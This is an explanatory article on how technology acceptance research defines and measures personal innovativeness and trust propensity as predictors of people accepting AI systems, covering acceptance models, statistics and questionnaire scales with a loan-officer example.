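# Personal Innovativeness and Trust Propensity in the Acceptance of AI Systems

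## What acceptance of an AI system means and how it is studied

Personal innovativeness and trust propensity are two dispositions that researchers use to explain why people react differently to the same artificial intelligence (AI) system. Personal innovativeness is a person's willingness to try new information technology. Trust propensity is a fairly stable tendency to trust before having evidence about the particular person or system. Much of the work on both belongs to technology acceptance research, a field between psychology and information systems that studies why people do or do not adopt a new technology. Most of its evidence comes from questionnaires.

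Two loan officers at the same bank, Ana and Ben, review an application that software has scored and recommended declining. Both see the same score and the same reasons for it. Ana declines the application, while Ben overrules the software and approves it. Ben may have seen the software get a similar case wrong last week. Ana may be short of time, or her manager may expect her to follow the score. The two may also differ as people. Ana may trust machines in general, or be the sort of person who installs every new program the day it comes out. A researcher who sees only the two decisions cannot tell these explanations apart.

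### What counts as an AI system

The loan software is a decision aid, meaning that it advises and a person decides. Acceptance research also covers recommenders, which pick out films or products for a user, as well as chatbots and systems that decide by themselves, such as one that would turn the applicant down without an officer. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) has an equally broad scope, covering any semi-automated or automated decision system, including robots.

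Such a wide category causes problems in surveys. *What factors contribute to the acceptance of artificial intelligence?* (Kelly, Kaye and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2023) reviewed 60 studies and found that 31 did not define AI and 38 did not define it for the participants. A respondent who says she would use "AI" may be thinking of a voice assistant or a self-driving car, so her answer reflects her own idea of AI. That idea has probably changed since the reviewers ran their search in September 2021, before general-purpose chatbots became widely used.

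### Five outcomes under one word

Researchers define "acceptance" in different ways and so measure different things. Kelly and colleagues define it as the intention or willingness to use, buy or try something. Blut, Chong and colleagues use the word interchangeably with "adoption" in *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*. Other researchers ask about trust or count how often people follow advice.

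| Outcome | What it is | What a researcher would ask or record |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | A judgement of how far the officer can rely on this particular system | "Does this software assess applicants competently?" |
| Trust | Willingness to be vulnerable to the system's output | "Would you let the score settle a case that you could not check?" |
| Intention to use | The officer's own report of how likely she is to use the system | "Do you plan to use the software in the next three months?" |
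| Use | Whether and how often she works with the system | Sessions per week |
| Reliance | What she does with the output | The share of recommendations she follows, changes or ignores |

The Trustworthiness Assessment Model connects several of these. Schlicker and colleagues based it on psychological models of how people judge one another's characteristics, such as personality. It starts with actual trustworthiness, for example how accurate and fair the loan software really is. Ana and Ben cannot observe this directly, so each forms a perceived trustworthiness from cues, such as an error they remember or a certificate from a testing body. If Ben goes by his own experience and Ana by the certificate, they can reach different judgements of the same system. For the later steps, Schlicker and colleagues follow an older model of trust in organizations, in which perceived trustworthiness influences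 trust and trust influences behaviour.

Trust propensity is separate from the cues in this scheme because a person has it before encountering any of them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may matter most in unfamiliar situations, where people have little other information. They also warn against inferring a person's disposition to trust machines from their disposition to trust people.

The last link, from trust to behaviour, is loose. Ben may trust the software and still work through a large loan by hand, because a mistake would be expensive. Ana may follow it without particularly trusting it, because she has ten minutes left or because everyone else in the office does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) likewise describes people who think little of a system but have to rely on it. Some researchers call following advice "demonstrated trust", which obscures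 the difference between trust and behaviour. People can also use a system without choosing to. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who chats with an AI chatbot that looks like a human agent.

Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. If the applicant was a good risk, Ben made the better decision. A trait that makes people follow AI advice more often could therefore leave them worse off, and a questionnaire about intentions would not detect this.

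### From beliefs to use

The surveys mostly use two models. The older is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s. Its two central beliefs are perceived usefulness, the belief that a system will help with one's tasks, and perceived ease of use, the belief that using it will take little effort. In the model, both beliefs increase the intention to use the system, which leads to use.

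By 2003 the model had at least seven competitors. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, tested eight models against each other on 215 employees in four organizations, whom they questioned three times over six months. They then merged the eight into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, or UTAUT. It keeps usefulness and ease under new names (performance expectancy and effort expectancy) and adds two more beliefs. Social influence is the sense that people who matter think one should use the system. Facilitating conditions are the equipment and help that a person believes to be available. In outline:

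> usefulness, ease of use, social influence → intention to use → use
>
> available support → use

Support bypasses intention in this scheme: Ana may fully intend to use the loan software and give up because nobody can reset her password.

In the 2003 data, usefulness and closely related beliefs from the other models were the strongest predictors of intention throughout. Ease of use mattered just after training, then faded. Social influence mattered only where the employer required people to use the system, and mostly in the early months. Venkatesh and colleagues also let the strength of these effects vary with gender, age, experience and whether use was voluntary, but not with any personality trait. A later version for consumers, UTAUT2, added enjoyment, price and habit.

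The two models are still standard in research on AI acceptance. *AI-Automation Tooling in Computer Engineering Education* (2026) uses beliefs from both to study AI tools in a classroom. According to *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026), hundreds of surveys have modelled the acceptance of generative AI in universities alone. Gursoy and colleagues argued in 2019 that the old predictors were irrelevant to intelligent technology, and proposed a model that begins with social influence, enjoyment and how human the device seems. Their argument goes too far, at least for usefulness, which predicted the acceptance of AI across several industries in the review by Kelly and colleagues.

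### Traits, antecedents, mediators and moderators

A trait is a characteristic that a person carries from one situation to the next. If Ana's trust in the loan software comes from a trait, it should show up elsewhere too:

> Ana's trust propensity → trust in the spam filter, the route planner and the loan software

An antecedent is a variable that raises or lowers an outcome, directly or through other variables. Trust propensity is an antecedent of reliance if people who have more of it follow the software more often:

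> trust propensity → following the recommendation

A mediator is a variable through which another variable has its effect. Perhaps Ana's disposition makes her read the cues generously, and it is the resulting judgement that leads her to follow the advice:

> trust propensity → perceived trustworthiness of the software → following the recommendation

A moderator changes how strongly one variable affects another, so it acts on an arrow. Ana and Ben might both find the software useful, and that belief might do more to make Ana want to use it because she likes new technology:

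> perceived usefulness → intention to use (personal innovativeness makes this arrow stronger or weaker)

*The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (Baron and Kenny, 1986) is the standard account of the difference between moderators and mediators. Moderators specify when an effect holds, while mediators explain how or why it occurs. The paper's example of a mediator is intention, through which attitudes affect behaviour, and intention has the same role in the acceptance models. In AI research, *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies and found that usefulness affected acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes.

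A mediation claim makes the strong assumption that the outcome does not cause the mediator. Ana may have come to regard the software as trustworthy because she has followed it for months without a mishap, in which case the outcome would have caused the mediator. Surveys that measure everything once are common, and they cannot rule this out. *Faculty Acceptance of Generative AI in Higher Education* (Alotaibi, 2026) pooled only studies of this kind.

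### Reading the numbers

A correlation, written *r*, shows how closely two measures go together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive one). Blut and colleagues pooled 1,935 samples with 737,112 users and found a correlation of .64 between usefulness and intention, and .50 between intention and use.

Those are corrected correlations. Questionnaires measure with some random error, which makes a relation look weaker than it is. Analysts correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how free a measure is from random error. If both reliabilities are .80, an observed correlation of .48 becomes .60. Comparing a corrected correlation from one paper with an uncorrected one from another is therefore misleading.

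Pooled figures can also differ for reasons that no correction removes. Alotaibi reports a correlation of only .26 between usefulness and intention for university teachers and generative AI. Even if that figure is uncorrected, correcting it for reliabilities of .70 would raise it only to .37. Results also varied between the studies in that analysis, and sampling error could not explain 71 to 94 per cent of the variation, depending on the relation. Baron and Kenny observed that researchers typically look for moderators when a relation is inconsistent, for example when it is strong in one group and weak in another.

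A regression coefficient describes how much the predicted outcome changes when one predictor rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. In acceptance studies the unit is usually the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. When Venkatesh and colleagues tested the technology acceptance model on employees who could choose whether to use a system, the coefficients in the first round were .55 for usefulness and .22 for ease of use. Among employees who found the system equally easy to use, those who scored one standard deviation higher on usefulness therefore scored on average .55 of a standard deviation higher on intention to use it.

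A predictor's coefficient depends on which other predictors are in the equation. In the meta-analysis by Blut and colleagues, usefulness had a coefficient of .31 for intention. This dropped to .06 when they added compatibility, which is how well a technology fits the user's values, needs and habits. Usefulness and compatibility correlate at .70 and explain many of the same differences between people, so the drop does not mean that usefulness stopped mattering. Statistical significance does not measure how much a predictor matters either. It means that a coefficient this far from zero would be rare if the true value were zero. In a large sample, even a very small effect can be significant, as social influence was in the same analysis with a coefficient of −.05.

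Explained variance, or *R*², is the share of the differences between people that the predictors together account for. With a single predictor it is the squared correlation, so a correlation of .50 explains 25 per cent. Blut and colleagues found that UTAUT2 predicted people's stated intentions much better than their behaviour, explaining 63.2 per cent of the variance in intention and 36.2 per cent in use.

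A result from Venkatesh and colleagues has done much for the reputation of moderators. In their pooled data from three rounds, the predictors alone explained 27 per cent of the variance in intention, and adding moderation raised this to 69 per cent, both adjusted for the number of predictors. But pooling counted each of the 215 people three times, giving 645 observations, and the model with moderation had about thirty more terms. Within any single round, moderation raised the adjusted figure by 8 to 11 percentage points, which is still useful but far less than the 42 points in the pooled data. The moderators were gender, age and circumstances of use.

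A trait can raise acceptance, act as a moderator, or do both. Suppose the bank's officers rate their intention to use the loan software from 1 to 7. If innovative officers score one point higher than their colleagues, both among those who find the software useful and among those who find it useless, innovativeness raises intention but doesn't change how much usefulness matters. Suppose instead that innovative officers score 2 when they find the software useless and 6 when they find it useful, while their colleagues score 3 and 5. If half of each group finds it useful, both groups average 4, so innovativeness doesn't raise intention overall, but usefulness matters twice as much to the innovative officers. Detecting this second pattern requires a statistical test that includes a term multiplying the trait by usefulness. For personal innovativeness and trust propensity, researchers therefore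 need to test separately whether the trait raises acceptance and whether it changes how much other things, such as usefulness or an explanation, affect acceptance.

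## How personal innovativeness is defined and measured

To test whether personal innovativeness raises acceptance, researchers need a measure of innovativeness that does not already include acceptance. This rules out the field's best-known definition, which comes from Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new ideas and products spread. He called people innovative if they adopted something before others did.

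### Innovators by date of adoption

Rogers and Floyd Shoemaker defined innovativeness in 1971 as how early a person adopts an innovation relative to other members of the same social system. To measure it, a researcher collects adoption dates, calculates their average and standard deviation, and divides the distribution at fixed points into five categories. *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models* (Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava, 1990) gives the share of adopters in each category. The last column of the table applies the categories to the loan software, assuming that loan officers adopt it an average of 24 months after its release, with a standard deviation of 8 months.

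| Category | Share of adopters | Distance from the average date | Loan software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than 2 standard deviations before | Before month 8 |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 1 to 2 before | Months 8 to 16 |
| Early majority | 34% | Up to 1 before | Months 16 to 24 |
| Late majority | 34% | Up to 1 after | Months 24 to 32 |
| Laggards | 16% | More than 1 after | After month 32 |

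Rogers took the shares from the normal distribution. He expected adoption dates to follow this curve because people pass new ideas on to one another, much as in an epidemic. Mahajan and colleagues doubt that all products spread this way, and they object that Rogers never justified defining innovators as the first 2.5 per cent of adopters for every product. Even a product that half the country installs in a week has a first 2.5 per cent, so a person can belong to that group without being especially innovative.

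Frank Bass used "innovator" differently in another well-known model of how products spread, published in 1969. He meant people who decide when to buy without being influenced by how many others have already bought the product. They can buy at any stage, so someone who buys very late, regardless of what others do, would be an innovator for Bass and a laggard for Rogers.

A more serious problem with Rogers's categories is that using them to explain early adoption is circular. Suppose Ana started using the loan software in month 5. Saying that she started early because she is an innovator only restates that she started early, since she is classed as an innovator for starting before month 8.

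Rosen (2005), in *The Effect of Personal Innovativeness on Technology Acceptance and Use*, adds two practical objections. Researchers can calculate the score only after people have adopted a product, so they cannot use it to predict adoption. The score also applies to only one product. An employee who adopts Excel before her colleagues and Word after them counts as innovative for one program and not for the other, although the two are very similar.

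Adoption dates can still help predict later adoption. If Ana was early with five older programs, a researcher can predict without circularity that she will be early with a sixth. But a correct prediction would only show that she is consistent. She may have been early each time because she is curious, or because her bank buys new software before other banks do.

In 1978, David Midgley and Grahame Dowling separated the disposition ("innate innovativeness") from the behaviour ("actualized innovativeness"). In their model, a person's situation, what she hears from others and her interest in the kind of product come between the two. Weon reports in *Innovativeness* that they thought it meaningless to interpret correlations between the trait and early adoption without modelling what comes between them. According to Rosen's review, Elizabeth Hirschman doubted in 1980 that innovativeness was a fixed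 personality trait at all, because it correlates highly with education, occupation and living in a city.

### Willingness instead of timing

In *A Conceptual and Operational Definition of Personal Innovativeness*, Agarwal and Prasad (1998) defined personal innovativeness as a willingness to try new information technology (IT). They meant any new IT, so the same trait covers both Excel and Word. They proposed it as a moderator of the beliefs in the acceptance models. Ana can have this willingness before the loan software exists, so it could in principle explain why she adopts the software early.

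The restriction to IT follows an argument from marketing. Goldsmith and Hofacker (1991), in *Measuring consumer innovativeness*, defined innovativeness as a predisposition to learn about and adopt new products within one domain. Someone who is always early to try new music may wear the same clothes for years, so a general score would poorly predict what they buy in either domain. Rosen regards Agarwal and Prasad's concept as basically the same idea applied to IT.

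The scale has four items, which Agarwal and Karahanna (2000) print in *Time Flies When You're Having Fun*. Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Here are the items in paraphrase, with answers that Ana might give:

| Item | Ana's answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| If I heard of a new information technology, I would find ways to experiment with it | 6 | 6 |
| I am generally hesitant to try new information technologies | 3 | 5 |
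| I am usually the first of my peers to try them | 4 | 4 |
| I like experimenting with them | 6 | 6 |

Agreeing that one is hesitant indicates low innovativeness, so the researcher reverses that answer by subtracting it from 8. Ana's score is the average of the last column, 5.25. The students Agarwal and Karahanna surveyed averaged 4.87 with a standard deviation of 1.07, which puts Ana about a third of a standard deviation above them. A researcher who forgot to reverse the answer would give her 4.75 and place her below average. The scale has no cut-off for calling someone innovative, so researchers can interpret a score only by comparing it with other people's.

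The scale includes a reverse-worded item because some people agree with whatever a questionnaire contains. A respondent who ticks 6 four times gets a 5 instead of a 6, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The drawback is that hesitation isn't quite the opposite of willingness. Ana might love experimenting with new software but still hesitate because she handles customers' financial records, so she could honestly agree with both statements. Reverse-worded items often fit badly with the rest of a scale. Agarwal and Karahanna had this problem with another scale in the same questionnaire, which measured the feeling of control over the Web, and advised others to replace its reverse-worded item. The "hesitant" item did better, with a loading (how strongly an item goes with its scale as a whole) above the usual minimum of .70.

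Agarwal and Prasad developed and validated the scale using the World Wide Web, then a recent innovation, as their test case. Agarwal and Karahanna's later study, also of the Web, illustrates what validation involves. In it, 288 business students completed the innovativeness scale along with scales for other variables, including confidence with software and playfulness. Each of the four items correlated more strongly with innovativeness than with any other variable, so the items appear to measure one thing, distinct from confidence and playfulness.

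A questionnaire that students fill in once can't show whether high scorers try new technology sooner, and these students had already used the Web for almost four years on average. Rosen reports a pilot study of about 360 business students in which those in quantitative subjects, such as finance and information systems, scored higher than those in marketing or management, as Rosen had expected. This is weak evidence that the scale measures willingness to try new technology in particular, because quantitative students may also be more confident with computers.

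The scale is also partly circular. Three of the items concern what a person likes, would do or holds back from, but the item about being first among peers measures past behaviour, as Rogers's criterion does, though in a milder form. If a survey finds that innovative people adopted a chatbot early, part of that correlation may come from respondents reporting the same early adoption twice.

### Rival measures

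Goldsmith and Hofacker's scale has six items, which researchers can reword for any domain. It differs from Agarwal and Prasad's mainly in counting learning about new products as well as adopting them. Someone who reads every review of new phones but never buys one is somewhat innovative by Goldsmith and Hofacker's definition, though perhaps not very willing to try new products.

The Technology Readiness Index measures people's propensity to embrace and use new technology, and innovativeness is one of its four parts. The others are optimism about technology, discomfort with it, and insecurity, which covers distrust and worries about harm. Parasuraman and Colby (2014), in *An Updated and Streamlined Technology Readiness Index*, cut the index from 36 statements to 16 using a survey of 878 American adults. They describe innovativeness as "a tendency to be a technology pioneer and thought leader".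 The four innovativeness statements cover advising others on new technology, being among the first of one's friends to acquire it, working it out without help, and keeping up with developments. Their combined reliability is .83.

The index measures something quite different from willingness to try. For example, a woman who works on a company's IT help desk might use a ten-year-old laptop at home. Colleagues come to her for advice, she can work out any new technology, and her job requires her to keep up. On the index's scale from 1 to 5, she could answer 5 to three of the statements and 1 to the one about acquiring things early. Her average of 4 would make her look quite innovative, but she would probably score low on Agarwal and Prasad's scale.

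The distinction between innovativeness and optimism also changed between surveys. Statements about preferring the most advanced technology and finding new technology stimulating grouped with optimism in the 1999 data but with innovativeness by 2012.

Mun Yi and Kirk Fiedler (2004), in *Beyond Innovation Characteristics*, used Rogers's categories but had people sort themselves. They showed 412 students and employees four short descriptions and had each person pick the one that fitted best. The innovative adopter, a category that merges Rogers's innovators and early adopters, buys early and relies on her own intuition. The early majority wait to see how others get on, the late majority wait for an established standard with plenty of support, and laggards buy only when it becomes necessary. Yi and Fiedler left the labels off because few people would choose to call themselves laggards.

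Of the 412 people, 49 picked the innovative description, 221 the early majority, 102 the late majority and 40 the laggards. Yi and Fiedler note that the two extreme groups, at 12 and 10 per cent, come close to the 16 per cent that Rogers's theory predicts for each. The early majority fits much less well, at 54 per cent against a predicted 34. About two thirds of the respondents put themselves in the earlier half of adopters. Students and IT workers may really adopt earlier than most people, or the respondents may have overstated how early they adopt, and one would need their actual purchase dates to tell which.

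Yi, Fiedler and Park (2006), in *Understanding the role of individual innovativeness in the acceptance of IT-based innovations*, compared this measure with Agarwal and Prasad's in two surveys, one of 412 people about online shopping and one of 222 healthcare professionals about handheld computers. They found that the two measures have much in common, but that the newer one has the advantage of placing people directly in a category. Its disadvantage for research on AI is that all four descriptions are about buying. Trying a free chatbot carries little risk, so even a person who is careful with money might try a dozen.

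### Similar traits

Openness to experience is one of the five broad dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. It covers curiosity about ideas, art and unfamiliar ways of living, so a very open person may have no interest in computers. Some researchers treat it as an antecedent of personal innovativeness. Lee and Yi, who surveyed 111 new users of a technology, proposed that openness affects how easy the technology seems through narrower traits, including innovativeness in IT. Nov and Ye (2008), in *Personality and Technology Acceptance*, also considered openness, along with resistance to change, as a possible explanation because it was unclear which personality traits make some people more innovative with IT than others.

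Computer self-efficacy is confidence in one's ability to do something with a computer. Agarwal and Karahanna measured it by having people imagine an unfamiliar software package and rate whether they could finish a job with it, for example with only the manual to help or with nobody around. Someone might be sure they could use the software but have no wish to try it, while some people try everything new and constantly need help. *The relationship between consumer innovativeness, personal characteristics, and online banking adoption* measures general innovativeness, innovativeness about the internet and internet self-efficacy separately, which is the right approach if a researcher wants to know which of them matters.

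Affinity for technology is harder to separate from personal innovativeness. It usually means a liking for engaging closely with technical systems, and the item about enjoying experiments would fit well in a scale for it. But personal innovativeness is specifically about new technology. Someone who spends weekends making an old computer faster has a high affinity for technology but may have no interest in replacing the computer.

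AI literacy, meaning knowledge of what AI systems can do and how to judge their output, is easier to distinguish from personal innovativeness because people can acquire it in a course. A course that teaches them how often AI systems are wrong might also make them less willing to try a new one.

Past use is behaviour, and it depends on money, spare time and what the employer provides. Midgley and Dowling call this actualized innovativeness. A survey that measures the trait by counting the AI tools someone has used defines innovativeness by behaviour, as Rogers did.

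### Three difficult cases

A good way to compare the definitions is to apply them to people who fit them badly, such as someone who tries every new AI model in its first week but keeps using none, a bank employee who has to use one for work, and a gadget enthusiast who refuses to use AI.

| Person | Rogers's categories | Agarwal and Prasad's scale | Technology Readiness Index, innovativeness part | Yi and Fiedler's descriptions |
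|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every model, keeps none | Innovator, if a trial counts as adoption | High | Probably high | Unclear, since she may buy nothing |
| Has to use a model at work | Innovator, if her bank is early | Should not change | May rise, if colleagues ask her for advice | Should not change |
| Loves gadgets, refuses AI | Innovator for gadgets, not an adopter of AI | High | High | Innovative adopter |

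The definition of personal innovativeness covers willingness to try new systems but does not include continued use. A woman who tries new systems and keeps none of them is therefore highly innovative. In a survey that measures intention to continue using a system, she would score high on innovativeness and low on intention, which would seem to contradict the theory. A weak correlation in such a survey is thus not good evidence against the trait.

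The scale is meant to measure an employee's own willingness to try new technology, so her score should not change just because the bank she works for adopts an AI model. But if the bank adopted the model before other workplaces did, she can truthfully agree that she was the first of her friends to try it, and her score goes up a little.

The gadget enthusiast is the hardest of the three to fit to Agarwal and Prasad's definition, because it covers *any* new information technology and he won't try AI. One can treat him as an exception, since a trait is only a tendency. His reasons may also be unrelated to novelty, for example if he objects to how companies obtained their training data. Or one can extend Goldsmith and Hofacker's argument and treat AI as a separate domain, so that he is innovative about gadgets but not about AI.

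Treating AI as its own domain would probably improve prediction, but it would also bring back the circularity that Agarwal and Prasad set out to avoid. The narrower the domain, the closer the trait comes to the intention it is supposed to explain. A respondent who agrees that she would find ways to experiment with a new AI tool has nearly said that she intends to use one. I would rather see intention correlate modestly with the general scale than strongly with four questions about AI.

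### How AI studies adapt the items

Researchers who study a particular AI system usually reword the items to suit it, which can change the meaning of the trait. Yu, Yang and Li (2024), in *Users' continuance intention towards an AI painting application*, surveyed 443 people in China who had used AI to make pictures. They define personal innovativeness as "the consistent and determined use" of a specific new technology. This definition replaces willingness to try any new technology with sustained use of one, so a person who tries every model but keeps using none would not count as innovative.

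The items Yu and colleagues used do not match the definition. All four concern new painting techniques, such as being the first among one's peers to try them, and none mentions AI or information technology. A watercolourist who is always experimenting with new papers and pigments would get a high score even if she found computers tedious. Later in the paper, Yu and colleagues explain one of their results by describing personal innovativeness as unique and forward-thinking creative ability, which is a third meaning. The items come closest to measuring eagerness to try new painting techniques, and the results are best interpreted as being about that.

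They also reworded the "hesitant" item positively, so that respondents rate how much they prefer to actively try new techniques. All four items are now worded positively, so someone who agrees with everything gets the highest possible score. The reliability of .82 is good, but habitual agreement can also raise reliability.

Yu and colleagues also required participants to have already tried AI painting, so their sample can't show whether willingness to try new technology explains who tries AI painting.

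### Being first once everyone has the tool

The item about being first among one's peers has much the same problem. If all of Ana's friends use a chatbot, her answer about that chatbot depends on whether she remembers who started using it first, perhaps years ago. Rewording the item to name a single product makes this worse, because the word "usually" doesn't make sense for something that can happen only once.

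The item's original wording concerns new information technologies in general, so it should remain useful after any one of them spreads, because new tools will keep appearing and some people will try them before their friends do. The data from Yu and colleagues fit this, though only for painting techniques. Their version of the item had the lowest average of the four, 3.08 against 3.62 to 3.69, but also the widest spread of answers, so it still separated respondents. Its loading was the weakest, at .70 compared with .83 to .86 for the others, perhaps because being first depends partly on one's friends. A software engineer who tries a new model three days after its release may be the last on her team to do so, while a retired teacher who tries it after a year may be the first among his friends.

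Parasuraman and Colby saw items become dated over a longer period. In 1999, 58 per cent of their American respondents agreed that doing financial business online was unsafe, but by 2009 only 38 per cent did. The average score on a short version of the index rose slightly over the same decade, from 100 to 103. They took this as a sign that some statements were losing their relevance as the technologies in them became commonplace. In the new version of the index, they replaced phrases like "computer programs" with "technologies".

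General wording stays usable for longer, but it leaves respondents to decide what counts as new. One person may think of a model released last week, and another of a chatbot she discovered last year that most of her colleagues would no longer call new. A researcher could avoid this by listing recent releases and asking people which they have tried. The answers would be more precise, but they would measure past use, which also depends on money, time and employers.

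## How trust propensity is defined and measured

Personal innovativeness might explain why Ana started using the loan software early, but not why she relies on its score to decide a case she can't check. Trust propensity is meant to explain why some people rely on a system in this way and others don't. Researchers first developed the concept for trust between people, and questionnaires about machines still reflect that origin.

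### Trust in people in general

The psychologist Julian Rotter made it possible to measure trust with a questionnaire. In 1967 he defined trust as an expectancy that one can rely on the word or promise of another person or group. He thought people generalize such expectancies, which would make trust a trait. For example, a child whose parents kept their promises might grow up expecting strangers to keep theirs.

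*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) quotes two typical items from Rotter's scale. One is that parents usually keep their promises. The other is that it's better to be cautious with strangers until they have shown they are trustworthy, and agreeing with this item indicates low trust.

Items about different kinds of people don't combine well into one score. Patent and Searle (2019), in *Qualitative meta-analysis of propensity to trust measurement*, reviewed 26 scales of trust propensity and the 179 studies that used them. They report that analyses of Rotter's scale have found two to four dimensions, typically including one for trust and one for caution. Two people can therefore get the same score for different reasons. Patent and Searle also object to items about particular roles, such as parents, students or experts. Public trust in experts has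 fallen, so a person's answer about experts may change even if their willingness to trust a stranger hasn't.

### Where propensity acts

Mayer and colleagues set out to explain why one person trusts another, as when an employee trusts her manager. They define propensity as a general willingness to trust others, and they distinguish it from three judgements about the person to be trusted. Ability is competence in the matter at hand, so one might trust a skilled analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

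Propensity acts at three points in the model:

> before any information about the other person: propensity → trust
>
> with information: propensity, perceived ability, benevolence and integrity → trust
>
> perceived ability, benevolence and integrity → trust (propensity changes the strength of this arrow)

In a further step of the model, trust and perceived risk influence whether a person takes a risk. Propensity has no direct link to risk-taking, so it affects behaviour only through trust. The 1995 propositions of Mayer and colleagues connect propensity to trust itself. Patent and Searle credit them with the idea that trusting people judge others to be more able or honest, and cite later studies that support it, but the propositions do not include it. In the loan software example, if Ana's propensity improves her opinion of the software, correcting that opinion should reduce her trust. If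 propensity acts on trust directly, she may agree that the software is mediocre and still go along with it.

The third point is the moderation claim, and it is less clear than it looks. Mayer and colleagues write that propensity can "enhance the effect" of the three judgements, which would make it a moderator that strengthens them. Their example is a capable manager of doubtful integrity who is generous to one employee. Whether she trusts him depends partly on her propensity. If he were good in all three respects, they add, she would clearly trust him. These invented ratings, from 0 to 10, fit the example:

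| What the employee knows about the manager | Trust if her propensity is low | Trust if her propensity is high |
|---|---|---|
| Poor in all three respects | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 3 | 7 |
| Good in all three respects | 9 | 9 |

When the manager goes from poor to mixed, trust rises by 6 points in the trusting employee and by 2 in the wary one. When the manager goes from mixed to good, trust rises by 2 points in the trusting employee and by 6 in the wary one. Propensity strengthens the effect of good information in the lower half of the table and weakens it in the upper half. Comparing only poor managers with good ones would show a rise of 8 points in both employees, wrongly suggesting that propensity has no moderating effect. Anyone who cites Mayer and colleagues for a moderating effect should therefore specify the range in which they expect it.

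### Believing people trustworthy and choosing to trust them

McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar split the disposition to trust into two parts in *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce* (2002), which concerns trust in online sellers. Faith in humanity is the belief that people in general are competent, benevolent and honest. Trusting stance is a strategy of dealing with people as if they were trustworthy, whatever one believes about them.

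Ben, for example, might think that half of his applicants exaggerate their income but still take each new applicant at her word, because constant suspicion would waste his time and drive customers away. He has little faith in humanity but a strong trusting stance. A scale that combined the two into a single score would place him in the middle, with people who are moderate on both.

### The case for a separate propensity to trust machines

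None of this yet concerns software. Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024), in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, argue that people also have a propensity to trust machines and that researchers should measure it separately. Their argument has four premises:

1. People form expectations about whole groups as well as about individuals, and automated technology can be such a group.
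2. People differ in these expectations, and the differences are fairly stable.
3. Someone's expectations about machines can differ from her expectations about people, because machines have different characteristics and she has had different experiences with them.
4. Specific traits predict specific outcomes better than general traits do.

If all four hold, the propensity to trust machines should predict trust in a particular machine better than the propensity to trust people does.

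A psychological measure of trust can apply to machines if people respond to them as if they had a will. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to a party that one perceives to act with volition. One could object that loan software has no will of its own and so isn't the sort of thing one can trust, but the definition depends on what people perceive. Scholz and colleagues point to research in which people automatically apply social categories to computers and treat them with some consideration.

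The third premise is the easiest to disprove with data. If people who readily trust others trusted technology just as readily, the two propensities would correlate almost perfectly and a separate scale for technology would be redundant. *Trust in a specific technology*, by McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011), made a related case for measuring trust in the technology itself, since most earlier research had measured trust in the people or firms behind it.

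The fourth premise is plausible but, as with innovativeness, narrow questions can make a scale look better than it is.

Even if all four premises are true, the new trait might have little to do with trust. Ana might simply like technology and agree with anything favourable about it, including that it is reliable. If so, a measure of her general attitude to technology should predict her trust in a machine as well as the propensity scale does, and adding the scale should not improve the prediction.

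### How to word the questions

The most direct way to measure trust propensity is to ask people whether they trust machines. Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, used short statements, such as one saying that the respondent usually trusts machines until there is a reason not to. Such items are quick to answer and obviously relevant.

Trust propensity scales also depend heavily on the word "trust". Patent and Searle warn that repeating it makes the items resemble one another, which raises a scale's reliability without adding much information. Respondents may also interpret the word differently, with one taking it to mean "it usually works" and another "I would stake my job on it".

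Scholz and colleagues tested six direct items, such as "My tendency to trust automated technological systems is high", and dropped them because a model with one underlying trait fitted the answers badly. One index of misfit was .137, above the .10 they would accept, but the other was .055, well within the range that counts as good.

A second choice is how specific the wording should be. Jessup and colleagues gave 55 people three questionnaires: an existing scale about trust in technology, the same scale with "technology" changed to "automated agent", and an older scale of potential for complacency about automation. They then had the participants play an investment game with a small humanoid robot, and used the size of the bets to measure trusting behaviour. Only the reworded scale significantly predicted both how trustworthy people found the robot and how they bet.

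This is a small study to base a rule on. With 55 people, a correlation has to reach about .27 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Correlations of .28 for one wording and .25 for another would therefore give the same result, one significant and the other not, although the two scales would be practically equal. "Automated agent" also describes a robot better than "technology" does, so some of the advantage may come from asking people about nearly the same thing twice.

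Rewording also has drawbacks. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines a well-known scale of trust in automated systems, warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated questionnaire by altering parts of it. And if every study words its questions for its own machine, nobody can compare the scores. Scholz and colleagues chose the term "automated technological systems", which covers robots, self-driving cars and loan software.

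### The PTT-A study

Scholz and colleagues developed a scale called PTT-A, for propensity to trust in automated technology. They collected 609 items from 52 existing trust scales and sorted them by what each item measured. Many measured something other than trust, such as enjoyment of a system. Of the 315 items that remained, they kept those that four experts rated as the best examples of each theme, rewrote some, and added new items for themes that had none.

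The resulting pool had 47 items in four groups. Three groups covered general beliefs about competence, benevolence and integrity, as in the model by Mayer and colleagues. The fourth covered trusting stance, which Scholz and colleagues broadened to include feeling good about trusting and willingness to accept uncertainty. Each item had one version about humans and one about automated technological systems. The two versions differ only in whom or what they are about, which makes the comparison between the two propensities unusually fair.

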